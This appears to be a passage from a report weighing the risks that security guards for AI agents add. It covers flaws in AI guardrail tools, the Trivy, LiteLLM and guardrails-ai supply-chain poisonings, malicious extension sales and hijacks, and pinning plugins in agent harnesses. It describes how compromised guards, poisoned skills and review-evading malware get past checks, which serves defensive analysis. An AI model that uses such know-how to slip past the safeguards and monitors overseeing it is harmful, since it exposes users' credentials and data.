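A few months after O'Callahan's article advised users to uninstall antivirus software other than Microsoft's, Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a similar flaw in Microsoft's own antivirus. They found it in May 2017, and Microsoft released a fix within days. Relying on built-in protection reduces the number of companies a user has to trust, but it doesn't remove this kind of risk.

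Security software can also weaken protection that already works. When a browser opens a secure page, it encrypts the connection and checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right website. Some antivirus products install their own certificate so that the browser accepts the antivirus program in place of the website. The program then decrypts the traffic, checks it for malware and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The user now depends on the antivirus company to check the site's certificate and choose strong encryption, and is unlikely to notice the change.

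Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how well these products did that job. Each browser begins a secure connection by sending a characteristic list of encryption options. If a connection is labelled as coming from Firefox but has a different list, another program has probably intercepted it. The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion connections, collected over a week at each of three services. The last column below is the product of the other two.

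| Service | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections made less secure | All connections made less secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% | 3.9% |
| Shopping websites | 6.2% | 32% | 2.0% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 54% | 5.9% |

Company network equipment caused many of the worst cases, so these figures overstate the role of antivirus on personal computers. But the researchers also tested 20 security products that run on the user's machine. Eighteen made connections less secure, and half introduced severe vulnerabilities. Interception improved security for some older browsers, but the gains were modest compared with the damage.

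The harm came partly from the choice to intercept secure connections, which products from McAfee, Norton and Malwarebytes, among others, didn't do. The study measured weaker encryption, but not how many people lost data because of it. A gateway for agents also sits in the middle of the traffic, so similar mistakes could weaken its users' connections.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A guard can cause great damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. The file required CrowdStrike's software to check a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and because it ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too. Many computers crashed again whenever they restarted.

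CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

Some customers had set CrowdStrike's software to stay a version or two behind the latest release, but that setting didn't cover this type of file. Guards for agents may have a similar gap if the program stays on one version while its detection rules come from the vendor's server.

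A checking plugin is unlikely to cause an outage on this scale. It normally runs as an ordinary program, so a crash would stop the agent if the plugin is fail-closed, or leave the agent unguarded if it is fail-open. Microsoft has since changed its rules for security companies to reduce the danger of such outages on Windows.

### Flaws in safety tools for AI

Researchers are already finding flaws in tools meant to make AI systems safer. Public databases give each known flaw an identifier that begins with CVE, and often a severity score out of 10.

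Guardrails AI is a framework for checking an AI model's inputs and outputs. Developers can install more checks from its Hub. *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that versions up to 0.6.7 could run a script supplied with one of these checks without properly validating it. Anyone able to publish a malicious check on the Hub could therefore run code on the computers of people who installed it. The entry lists no fixed version, although the framework had reached version 0.10 when NVD published the entry in May 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* also lists a 2024 flaw that let a malicious file run code when a user loaded it.

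LiteLLM is a gateway between applications and many AI models, and its administrators can write their own guards for the traffic. Its developers built a sandbox for testing this code. According to OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, the code could escape the sandbox and take control of the gateway. In LiteLLM's standard ready-to-run package, the gateway had full administrator rights within its container.

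By default, an attacker needed an administrator's credentials to reach the flaw, CVE-2026-40217, which made it less dangerous than it sounds. The short description published by GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, omits this condition. The flaw's severity score is 8.8 under one version of the scoring system and 7.5 under a newer one. LiteLLM fixed it by replacing its home-made sandbox with an established one.

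The third flaw, CVE-2026-41512, has a score of 9.9. It affected 0DIN AI Scanner, which looks for weaknesses in AI models and so isn't a guard in the sense used here. Security Point Break's *Critical AI Red-Team Scanner Flaw Revives an Old Security Lesson* (2026) reports that a logged-in user might be able to run any code inside the scanner's container. The scanner comes from Mozilla's AI security team, so well-known developers can also make such mistakes. OSV's *CVE-2026-41512* (2026) lists version 1.4.1 as the fix.

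The official records for the LiteLLM and 0DIN flaws rate exploitation as "poc", short for proof of concept. This means someone had demonstrated an attack, but the assessors had no evidence that criminals were using it. The rating in MITRE's *CVE-2026-41512* (2026) dates from the day the flaw became public, and the LiteLLM rating is from April, so neither would reflect later attacks.

### Trivy and the tools reached through it

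Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their software, often on a machine that also holds the keys for publishing that version. In March 2026 attackers used Trivy for a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches users through the official release or update of software they trust.

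The attack began with an earlier theft. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole an access token in late February by exploiting a mistake in the project's automated processes. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* (2026) gives Aqua's suspected explanation: it replaced the credentials gradually, and the attackers created new ones before the old ones stopped working.

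On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, redirecting 76 of its 77 version labels to their own code. Even developers who had chosen an older version by one of those labels received the malicious code. The redirection did not affect developers who used the one untouched label or had fixed the component to the exact fingerprint of its code.

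The altered component first searched the machine for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. It then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua removed the malicious program after a little over three hours, but the GitHub component remained dangerous for about twelve hours. The attackers returned on 22 March and published two more malicious packages. Aqua found no sign that they had reached its commercial product, which adopts changes from the free version after a delay and a security review.

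Some of the stolen keys gave the attackers access to other software. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their code, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they believed the attackers got in this way. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store for Python software, apparently using a key that the security scan had exposed.

LiteLLM said these versions were available for about 40 minutes, but OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports about three hours. The difference matters because developers usually download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to figures from the security company Snyk cited in Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Three hours would cover more than four times as many downloads as 40 minutes.

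According to OpenSourceMalware, research scientist Callum McMahon discovered the attack after his computer began to run out of memory. A plugin for his coding program needed LiteLLM and had installed it automatically. If the malware had used less memory, he might not have noticed it.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) also lists security tools from Checkmarx, communications software from Telnyx and some JavaScript packages. In April Microsoft (2026) also named the command-line version of Bitwarden, a password manager. OpenSourceMalware argues that the attackers chose security tools deliberately, because organisations trust them and give them wide access. It cites a security firm's claim that the group targeted only security-related software, but this goes too far, since Telnyx's software is for communications.

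At least two organisations have confirmed that they were victims. According to Hartman (2026), who followed the campaign for the SANS Internet Storm Center, the first was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help produce AI training data. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Nolan could not establish how the group got it.

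The European Commission was the second. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The Commission had received a malicious version through its normal software updates, and the attackers obtained one of its cloud access keys on 19 March, the day of the poisoned release. By the time security staff received the first alerts on 24 March, the attackers had taken 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data relating to websites for up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies.

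The data included names, email addresses and about 52,000 files related to outgoing emails. Most of those emails were automatic notices with little or no content, but automatic replies to users' messages may include what the users wrote. Another criminal group published all the data on 28 March. CERT-EU found no evidence that the attackers had altered the websites or reached the Commission's other cloud accounts.

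LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but attackers broke into it again. According to LiteLLM (2026), its own system built, signed and published a malicious version on 21 October. A digital signature helps users confirm that software came from its maker. This version did come from LiteLLM's system, so checking the signature would not have warned users that it was malicious.

### The malicious guardrails-ai release

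The closest case to a poisoned agent guard is guardrails-ai, the package developers install to use the Guardrails AI framework. At about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail* (2026), security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI blocked the package.

Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, citing the maintainers' report, traces the attack to an access token stolen from an employee. The attacker used the token to obtain the secrets needed to publish a release. The malicious version differed from the previous one by only about 15 lines of code. When an application on a Linux computer loaded the package, those lines downloaded another program and ran it.

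Guardrails AI's maintainers reported no evidence that user data had left through their systems, and no requests to those systems from the malicious version. These findings are reassuring about the company's servers, but they don't show whether credentials were stolen from users' computers. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) describes malware that stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages, and it lists several outside internet addresses associated with the attack. Stolen keys could have reached the attackers without passing through the maintainers' systems.

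In OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the maintainers told anyone who had installed the malicious version to treat the computer as potentially compromised and replace every credential it could access. They also cancelled all keys for their Hub and a related product on 13 May. They didn't say how many people had installed the malicious version or report any confirmed theft, so the damage is unknown.

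Even a response as quick as two hours can be too slow. In the Commission's case, the attackers used the stolen key to look for more secrets on the day they obtained it. Removing a malicious release from PyPI protects people who haven't installed it yet, but it doesn't protect keys that have already been stolen.

### The data a guard collects

A guard can also harm users through the data it was designed to collect. In February 2024 the FTC announced a case against Avast, which had promised that its antivirus software and browser extensions would protect people from online tracking. The agency said Avast collected users' browsing records and sold them through a subsidiary, Jumpshot, to more than 100 companies between 2014 and 2020. The records could reveal someone's religious beliefs, health concerns or financial situation.

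Avast said it removed identifying information before passing the data on. The FTC said the records still carried a unique identifier for each browser, which could help buyers link the records to individuals. Avast disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data from its products for advertising. It had closed Jumpshot in January 2020, after journalists reported on the sales.

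Avast's antivirus was a real product, so a test of how well it stopped malware would not have revealed that Avast sold users' browsing data through its subsidiary Jumpshot. Similarly, a test that counted only the attacks an agent guard blocked would not reveal whether the guard's vendor was misusing users' data.

An agent guard may handle information more sensitive than a list of websites, such as the text of emails. Guards such as MoltGuard and AI Guardian do at least some of their checking on remote servers, so users depend on how well the company protects their data, how long it keeps the data and who else receives it. Remote checking doesn't show that either company misuses the data.

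Data can also leak by accident. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that its records of guard decisions could include users' access keys in readable form if a custom guard returned the whole request it had examined. The keys could appear in spending logs visible to administrators and in technical records visible to anyone with access to the monitoring system. LiteLLM fixed the problem but listed its duration as unknown. The agent kept working normally, so its users had no reason to suspect a problem.

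### The reply from defenders of guards

Defenders of guards can point out that developers fix flaws once someone finds them. Symantec and Microsoft fixed the flaws Ormandy reported, and LiteLLM and 0DIN released corrected versions. A long list of known flaws may even mean competent people have examined a product closely. A guard with no entries in these databases could be very safe, or it may never have been examined.

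Most known flaws never harm most users, but attackers sometimes find a flaw before the vendor does. In 2020 the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi Electric disclosed that attackers had entered its network through a flaw in its antivirus software before a fix was available.

Updating a guard immediately fixes known flaws sooner but makes users more likely to install a compromised release before anyone detects it. Waiting a few days lowers that risk but leaves known flaws open longer. The safer policy depends on whether attackers are quicker to exploit old flaws or to compromise new releases, which may vary by guard.

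The stronger reply is that there is no public record of the attacks a guard prevents. CERT-EU could count the gigabytes taken from the Commission, but nobody publishes a report when Trivy finds a serious flaw and a developer fixes it. News reports therefore make security tools look worse than they are. Without the Montreal trial, for example, the threats that antivirus software blocked on participants' laptops would have attracted no attention.

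After the breach, CERT-EU told Trivy users to keep running regular vulnerability scans, but to move to a safe version and replace any exposed keys. It also recommended giving automated tools access to fewer secrets. A scanner doesn't need the keys for publishing software, so separating scanning from publishing would keep most of the benefit while limiting what a compromised scanner could steal. Limiting access is harder for a checking plugin, which may need to see private files and messages to judge an agent's actions.

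Users who avoid guards can still receive a poisoned update. McMahon received the malicious LiteLLM through an ordinary plugin, and a typical agent depends on many pieces of software unrelated to security. The relevant risk is therefore the amount a guard adds to what its user already faces.

A guard's benefits can be invisible, which is a good reason not to judge guards by their scandals. But a seller could make the same argument for a guard that does nothing, which would leave the same lack of evidence. Only a test or a field trial could show that a particular guard prevents enough attacks to justify its risks.

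### Comparing harm avoided with harm added

A comparison has to put both sides in the same units, such as the expected loss to one user in a year:

net benefit = *A* × *s* × *L* − (*F* + *R* + *D* + *W*)

*A* is the number of attacks that would succeed without the guard, *s* is the share of those attacks it prevents, and *L* is the average loss per attack. The other terms are losses the guard can cause. *F* is the expected loss from flaws in the guard, *R* from poisoned releases, and *D* from misuse or leaks of data. *W* is the cost of lost work, including outages and needless blocks. Any price charged for the guard also counts.

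| Quantity | Figures available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without a guard (*A*) | Failure rates in simulated tests; about 1% of skills in two marketplaces flagged as risky | How often real users face attacks |
| Share prevented (*s*) | Results for a few guards in simulated tests | Results from everyday use |
| Loss per attack (*L*) | A few reported breaches | The average, including attacks that cost nothing |
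| Flaws (*F*) | Severity scores and affected versions | How many users attackers reach through them |
| Poisoned releases (*R*) | Times, versions and a few confirmed victims | How often they happen per guard, and the total losses |
| Data (*D*) | Vendors' statements, the Avast case, one LiteLLM report | What vendors do with the data, and the harm to users |
| Lost work (*W*) | False-alarm rates; estimates for the CrowdStrike outage | The cost to ordinary users of agents |

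Severity scores are a poor substitute for the missing figures. They describe how bad an attack could be and how hard it would be to carry out, not how likely a particular user is to be attacked. The score of 9.9 for 0DIN AI Scanner doesn't mean its users were likely to lose data.

The risk from poisoned releases is easier to explore because the length of exposure is known. Suppose a guard has one malicious release in a year, and it stays available for two hours, as the guardrails-ai one did. Someone whose computer installs the latest version once a day has a 2 in 24 chance of receiving it, or about 8%. For someone who updates once a month, the chance is about 0.3%.

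Nobody knows how many guards have such a release each year, so suppose it is 1 in 50, and that the theft of a user's keys costs $10,000. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The expected yearly loss is then $10,000 × 1/50 × 2/24, or about $17, for someone who updates daily, and about 55 cents for someone who updates monthly.

The OpenSkillRisk results for Gemini 3 Flash imply that, with 20 skill uses a day and 1% of them risky, the guard would prevent about 16 unsafe actions a year if it were always loaded. If it were installed but not always loaded, it would prevent about one every two years. The table shows how much an average unsafe action would have to cost for the guard's benefit to exceed the risk from poisoned releases alone.

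| Guard | Daily updates | Monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Always loaded | $1.07 | $0.04 |
| Merely installed | $30 | $0.99 |

On these assumptions, the always-loaded guard is probably worth the risk of a poisoned release. Needless blocks are a larger problem, since by the earlier estimate they cost about $12 for every unsafe action prevented. A guard that is installed but not always loaded has nearly the same access and the same risk from updates, but provides only about one-thirtieth of the benefit.

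The more an attacker could steal through a guard, the more harm the guard must prevent to be worth using. If one poisoned release would cost an organisation $1 million and everything else stayed the same, the average unsafe action would have to cost about $107 to justify the always-loaded guard with daily updates, and about $3,000 to justify the one that is only installed. This is why a company shouldn't give a weak guard access to its most valuable keys. The figures don't show that guards suit individuals better than companies, because an organisation might also lose more from each unsafe action.

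How much risk a guard removes also depends on the protection already in place. The tests of this guard didn't compare it with each harness's strictest permission controls. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's stricter settings stopped about as many attacks as their guard did. If someone already uses such settings, a guard has fewer attacks left to prevent, but its flaws, updates and data collection are just as risky. O'Callahan's objection is therefore stronger the more protection a harness already has.

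## Does a trustworthy guard stay trustworthy after updates and sales?

Any judgment of a guard applies to one version from one owner, and both can change while the guard stays installed. Browser extensions provide the best record of such changes. Like guards, they are small add-ons that can see much of what their users do, and most update automatically.

A good add-on can turn bad in four ways. Its developer may sell it to someone who misuses it, or its publisher may start exploiting users after years of good conduct. A criminal may hijack the account that publishes its updates. The developer may also abandon it and leave part of it for a stranger to claim.

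### Sold to a new owner

QuickLens was a Chrome extension that searched the web for images on the user's screen. Its developer published it on 9 October 2025 and offered it for sale two days later, according to VPNCentral's *QuickLens Chrome Extension Turns Rogue with Script Injection Attack*. The extension earned a "Featured" badge from Google and had about 7,000 users when it passed to a new owner on 1 February 2026. On 17 February the new owner released an update that removed security protections from every web page a user visited. TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* reports that the update also stole data from cryptocurrency wallets.

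QuickLens's image search still worked, so users had little reason to suspect anything. Researchers found the malicious code, and the extension was no longer in the store when The Hacker News (2026) covered the case in March, so discovery took at most six weeks. ShotBird, a screenshot extension with 800 users, came from the same original developer and also turned malicious after an apparent sale. It was still in the store when the article appeared.

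John Tuckner, founder of the security company Secure Annex, bought an extension named Website Blocker for $50, paid a $5 transfer fee and changed the extension to redirect traffic as a demonstration. He told CyberScoop that it was "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension changes hands.

When an extension is sold, the buyer also gets its ratings, install count and badges, because the store attaches them to the listing. Permissions that users have granted also stay in force. Make Tech Easier, a technology website, notes that attackers look for extensions that already have many users and wide permissions.

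The possibility that an add-on will be sold to a new owner weakens the argument that reputation keeps sellers honest. A developer who hopes to sell more software has a reason to protect their reputation, but a new owner can exploit users' trust with a single update. Dishonest buyers may also outbid honest ones. Suppose a free extension has 7,000 users and earns nothing. An honest buyer has little reason to pay for it, while a thief who expects to make 50 cents from each user could pay up to $3,500.

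Many developers may be willing to sell. Krebs on Security (2021) cited data from the extension-tracking site chrome-stats.com showing that more than 100,000 of about 150,000 extensions were effectively abandoned or had not been updated in over two years. Some were probably finished and needed no changes.

LayerX, a browser security company, found several extensions that gained malicious functions immediately after they changed owners. Shortly before the malicious updates, someone had registered the web addresses that controlled the extensions, which suggests the buyers had planned the attacks. Harmless sales rarely make the news, so it is hard to tell from these cases what share of sold extensions turn malicious.

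Researchers could measure the effect of a sale by tracking extensions whose listed developer changes and comparing them with similar ones whose developer stays the same. If 5% of the sold extensions and 1% of the others turned malicious within a year, a study with about 280 extensions in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Turned by its own publisher

On 1 December 2025, Koi reported that five Chrome and Edge extensions had turned malicious in mid-2024, when they had more than 300,000 installations. One of them, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installations and badges from Google. The publisher had uploaded three of the five in 2018 or 2019. Koi attributes the extensions to a group it calls ShadyPanda and does not mention a sale.

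A single automatic update gave all five extensions the same malware. They contacted a server every hour and ran whatever code it sent, with full access to the browser. They also recorded every website the user visited. If someone opened the browser's developer tools to inspect them, they behaved harmlessly. When Koi published its findings, more than a year after the update, the stores had only recently removed the extensions.

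Koi's headline figure of 4.3 million infected users is a poor measure of this danger, because about 4 million of them had other extensions from the same publisher. Koi also identifies the group from shared servers and similar code. That evidence doesn't prove that the same people controlled Clean Master from the start, so it could have changed hands in an unrecorded sale.

An expert who examined Clean Master in 2023 couldn't have found the hourly connection, because the publisher hadn't added it yet. Continuous monitoring might have caught it sooner. Koi sells such monitoring, but it is right that a one-off review can't catch changes made later.

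Four weeks later, Koi linked more than 85 other extensions to the group. These were still harmless, but Koi warned that any of them could turn malicious with the next update. Such links can be unreliable, though. In February 2026, Koi withdrew a web address it had listed as part of the operation because it had found no evidence of a connection. Tracking these extensions for a few years would show whether Koi's warning was justified.

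### Hijacked through its developer's account

Cyberhaven's Chrome extension is closer to an agent guard than either of these. Companies install it to stop employees from moving confidential data into unsafe places. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024), it can detect an employee copying files from an important database into an insecure tool, then block the transfer or ask for an explanation.

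On 24 December 2024, an attacker phished a Cyberhaven employee's credentials for the Chrome Web Store and used them to publish a malicious version of the company's Chrome extension. *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024), by the company's chief executive, describes what followed. The malicious code became active at 1:32 am UTC on 25 December. Staff detected it at 11:54 pm, more than 22 hours later, and removed the package within an hour, but the code stayed active until 2:50 am on 26 December. Cyberhaven notified affected customers about ten hours after the discovery.

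The malicious version could steal the cookies that keep people logged in to websites, and it seemed to target accounts for social media advertising and AI services. SiliconANGLE reported that Cyberhaven's extension and the others then known to be compromised had more than 400,000 users, but only browsers that updated during those 25 hours received Cyberhaven's malicious version.

The attack was part of a larger campaign. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that consultants at Booz Allen Hamilton identified more than 30 other extensions that attackers might have compromised, with over 2.6 million users in total.

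Cyberhaven found the attack much faster than anyone found Clean Master's malware. One likely reason is that the rightful owner of a hijacked extension is also a victim, with a strong reason to look for the intruder and tell customers. If the owner is the attacker, only outsiders can warn users.

### Abandoned and claimed by a stranger

AgreeTo, an add-in for scheduling meetings from Microsoft Outlook, entered Microsoft's store in December 2022. Like other Outlook add-ins, it loaded its contents from the developer's web address each time someone opened it. The developer later stopped working on the add-in, and the address became available. An attacker claimed it and put up a fake Microsoft login page, which appeared inside Outlook without a new submission to the store.

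When Koi exposed the operation on 11 February 2026, it recovered more than 4,000 stolen Microsoft account credentials. The attacker ran at least 12 sets of fake pages and had other ways of reaching people, so it is unclear how many of the victims had used AgreeTo. Koi also doesn't know exactly when the attacker took over the address. Google had removed AgreeTo's dead Chrome extension a year earlier, but Microsoft had left the Outlook version in its store.

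The attacker seems to have used only the fake login page, but could also have read and changed users' email, because AgreeTo still had permission to do both. An abandoned guard that relies on a remote server could expose its users in a similar way if the vendor let the server's web address lapse.

Many agent skills have a related weakness because they depend on repositories, the online folders where developers keep code. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report from AIR, which sells protection for agent add-ons, refers to the hijacking of 925 skills through their repositories. These skills were already in use on 134,000 agents.

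### Updates carry fixes and attacks

Automatic updates let a developer quickly repair every copy of a program, including those whose users never think about security. Cyberhaven used them to deliver a clean version of its extension to the browsers that had received the malicious one. An attacker who controls the developer's account, or a new owner, can deliver malicious code just as easily. A browser generally can't distinguish a repair from an attack by the account alone.

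Waiting a week before installing each update would help with some of these cases but not others.

| Case | Time from malicious update to discovery | Would a week's wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven (hijacked) | 22 hours | Yes |
| QuickLens (sold) | Six weeks at most | Only if researchers found it within a week |
| Clean Master (turned by its publisher) | More than a year | No |

A week's wait would also have avoided the poisoned releases of Trivy and guardrails-ai, which their makers or outside researchers discovered within hours. Waiting works best against hijacks, because someone honest still runs the product. It also depends partly on other people installing the update first. If everyone waited a week, attacks that only users notice would take longer to discover, although developers and security researchers could still inspect new releases immediately.

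### When a larger company buys a guard

Most of the known buyers of guards are established companies, and there is no sign that they bought the guards to exploit users. Of the 28 tools that the Agent Security Index marks as acquired or parent-owned, six are prompt-injection filters. *13 Best Generative AI Security Tools I Compared for 2026* (2026), a guide from the software company Superblocks, gives the dates of several purchases. The table lists these dates and the products' later status.

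| Product | Buyer and date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Check Point, September 2025 | Renamed Check Point AI Guardrails |
| CalypsoAI | F5, September 2025 | Renamed F5 AI Guardrails; its old website redirects |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne, deal signed August 2025 | Built into SentinelOne's main security platform |
| LLM Guard | Palo Alto Networks, through its July 2025 purchase of Protect AI | Development ended in July 2026 |

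Someone who chose Lakera Guard now depends on Check Point to maintain it and handle the text it scans. That may be an improvement, since a large security company can afford more staff and has more to lose from a scandal. But customers should find out whether the data terms have changed and whether they can still buy the guard separately. Tests of the old product may also be a poor guide to the new one if Check Point has replaced its detection models.

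Development has ended on LLM Guard, which the online directory *AI-Powered Cybersecurity Tools* links to Protect AI's code repository. Installed copies can keep running, so users may not notice, but they will receive no fixes for new flaws or improvements against new attacks. Because the code is open source, other programmers could continue it under another name, but users would then have to decide whether to trust them.

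LLM Guard may have ended for reasons unrelated to the purchase. Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI systems, stayed open source after OpenAI bought it in March 2026, according to the software comparison site Toolradar. Independent projects also stop getting updates. Vigil, another guard in the index, isn't marked as acquired, but its last code update was in January 2024.

### Pinning a reviewed version

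Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version, so it doesn't update automatically. A plugin store or a company can review that version and record its fingerprint, a long string of characters calculated from the contents. If anyone changes the contents, the fingerprint changes too. Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling an unpinned Claude Code plugin fetches the latest code from the main branch of its repository, which may differ from the code installed before.

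A pinned guard also misses fixes until someone reviews a newer version and pins it. The table compares four ways of updating, assuming that the user doesn't inspect the code and that each malicious release is removed once someone discovers it.

| Update policy | Average delay in receiving a fix | Chance of receiving a malicious release available for 25 hours | Average time running a malicious release discovered after 30 days |
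|---|---|---|---|
| Install the latest version every day | Half a day | 100% | 29.5 days |
| Install each version a week after release | 7 days | 0% | 23 days |
| Install the latest version every 30 days | 15 days | 3.5% | 15 days |
| Never update | No fix arrives | 0% | 0 days |

Never updating avoids every malicious release but leaves each newly discovered flaw unfixed. Monthly updates reduce exposure to hijacks but delay repairs by two weeks on average, which could be serious if attackers are already using a flaw. A sensible compromise is to pin routine versions and update quickly for urgent repairs, but this requires someone to read the security notices and judge which repairs are urgent, and few home users will do that.

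Pinning a guard to one version also freezes only the code in that version. Clean Master received new instructions from a server every hour, so pinning it after the malicious update would not have helped. The same limit applies to any guard that relies on its vendor's server for decisions.

Pinning a plugin works only if the harness checks what it has installed. AIR reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not properly verify pinned plugins, so someone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code. A new owner or a hijacker might have that control, so the flaw could expose people to the very changes they pinned their plugins to avoid.

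Two of the four harnesses had fixes before AIR published its findings. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists the fixed versions as Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June, and Codex 0.146.0, whose fix AIR verified on 12 August. It found no fix for GitHub Copilot as of 27 September. Google doesn't plan to repair Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product for most users. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the repair is to compare the installed code with the pin and stop if they differ.

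Anthropic didn't mention the fix in Claude Code's release notes, so users who read them before deciding whether to update had no reason to hurry. Anyone who stayed on an older version of Claude Code would still have the flaw, even if they had pinned their plugins carefully.

OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden npm plugin and hook install integrity flow* describes an option to pin plugins installed from npm, a public store for JavaScript software. OpenClaw also records a fingerprint of each plugin's contents, warns the user if it no longer matches during an update, and can search for plugins without a pin. After a warning, the user still has to find out why the contents changed unexpectedly.

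### Notices, fresh consent and renewed review

The most direct remedy for secret sales is to tell users when an extension changes owner. Matt Frisbie, who writes about building extensions, took up the problem in *Tracking Browser Extension Ownership* (2024) and made an extension, Under New Management, that checks whether the developer details of a user's other extensions have changed. If QuickLens's listed details changed with its sale, this could have alerted its users, perhaps up to 16 days before the malicious update.

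But a buyer who takes over a whole company, or keeps the old developer's name and contact details, may cause no visible change. Cyberhaven's hijacker needed no change of owner, and Koi reports none for Clean Master. Users also can't learn much about a new owner's intentions from a notice. Learning that an unknown firm had bought QuickLens might have given them good reason to remove it, but Check Point's purchase of Lakera would give them no reason to remove that guard.

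Asking for consent again would give users a chance to leave before the new owner receives their data. Chrome already does this when an update needs permissions that trigger a new warning, but a guard with wide access may not need more permissions to start stealing data. A store could suspend all of an add-on's permissions after a sale until the user agrees again. It could do the same when an add-on starts collecting new data, a change that Urban VPN's existing users never had to approve.

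A new review after each sale or major update could catch malicious code that didn't exist when the store first approved an add-on. But review can still miss malicious code. According to *The Ownership Transfer Blind Spot*, a blog post from the security company Spin.AI, the Chrome Web Store approved the updates that made QuickLens and ShotBird malicious. Some malware also hides from reviewers. One extension linked to ShadyPanda waited three days before activating, then ran its harmful code on only about 10% of page loads. A reviewer who tested it on the first day would not see the code run, and one who tested it after the three days would need to load about 22 pages for a 90% chance of seeing it.

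After the hijack, Cyberhaven stopped giving senior developers standing access to its store account and arranged for security staff to be told about every new release. It also planned to host the extension itself, check its integrity on customers' computers, and let customers control when they received new versions. These measures should make another hijack harder to carry out and easier to detect, but they would do little to protect customers if a future owner of Cyberhaven misused the product.

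No published study seems to have measured how well any of these remedies protects users. A store could test ownership notices by showing them to a random half of an extension's users after each sale. Researchers would compare how many people in each half removed extensions that later turned malicious, and how many removed ones that stayed harmless. If the notice raised both figures equally, it would have made people suspicious of sales without helping them tell the two kinds of extension apart. A store could test fresh consent the same way, by cancelling permissions for a random half of users and recording who grants them again.

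## Do independent tests, seals and legal certification inform buyers?

Most of those remedies need someone more skilled than the user to examine a guard and re-examine it when it changes. Laboratories have done this for antivirus products for decades, while other companies have sold seals of approval to websites. The laboratories' results have been somewhat useful to buyers, but the best-known seal was misleading because untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to carry it.

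### How an antivirus test works

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory founded in 1999, tests home security products by attacking computers that run them. Staff expose a protected Windows machine to a threat from the internet, watch what happens, and return the machine to a clean state before the next case. *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2024* (2024) counts a product as successful if the malware isn't running at the end and has done no significant harm to the system.

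The choice of threats affects what the score means. In the 2024 test, the machines ran up-to-date versions of Windows 10 and other programs, which AV-Comparatives says made it very hard to find attacks that exploit software flaws. The score is therefore a poorer guide for someone with an old, unpatched computer. The laboratory also looks beyond obviously suspicious websites. During its test of 20 home products between February and May 2026, it found malware on Fab.com, a marketplace for digital assets, according to a release carried by the news agency AAP.

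Some products ask the user what to do, so testers need a rule for how to answer. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* tells testers to always choose "Allow". If the product still stops the malware, it gets full credit. If the machine is compromised, the result is "user-dependent". Trusted Reviews' *Understanding antivirus test results* advises readers to look at this category alongside the threats blocked and missed. If a product faces 500 threats, blocks 480, leaves 15 to the user and misses 5, a user who always refuses is protected from 99% of them, and one who always clicks "Allow" from 96%.

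Another laboratory, MRG Effitas (2024), passes a product if its alert is straightforward and clearly recommends blocking the action, so the same product could do better there than at AV-Comparatives. For agent guards, AV-Comparatives' "Allow" rule seems safer, since people who receive dozens of approval requests stop reading them.

A product could block every threat by blocking everything, so AV-Comparatives also counts false alarms. It visits harmless websites and installs harmless programs, then records how many of each the product wrongly blocks.

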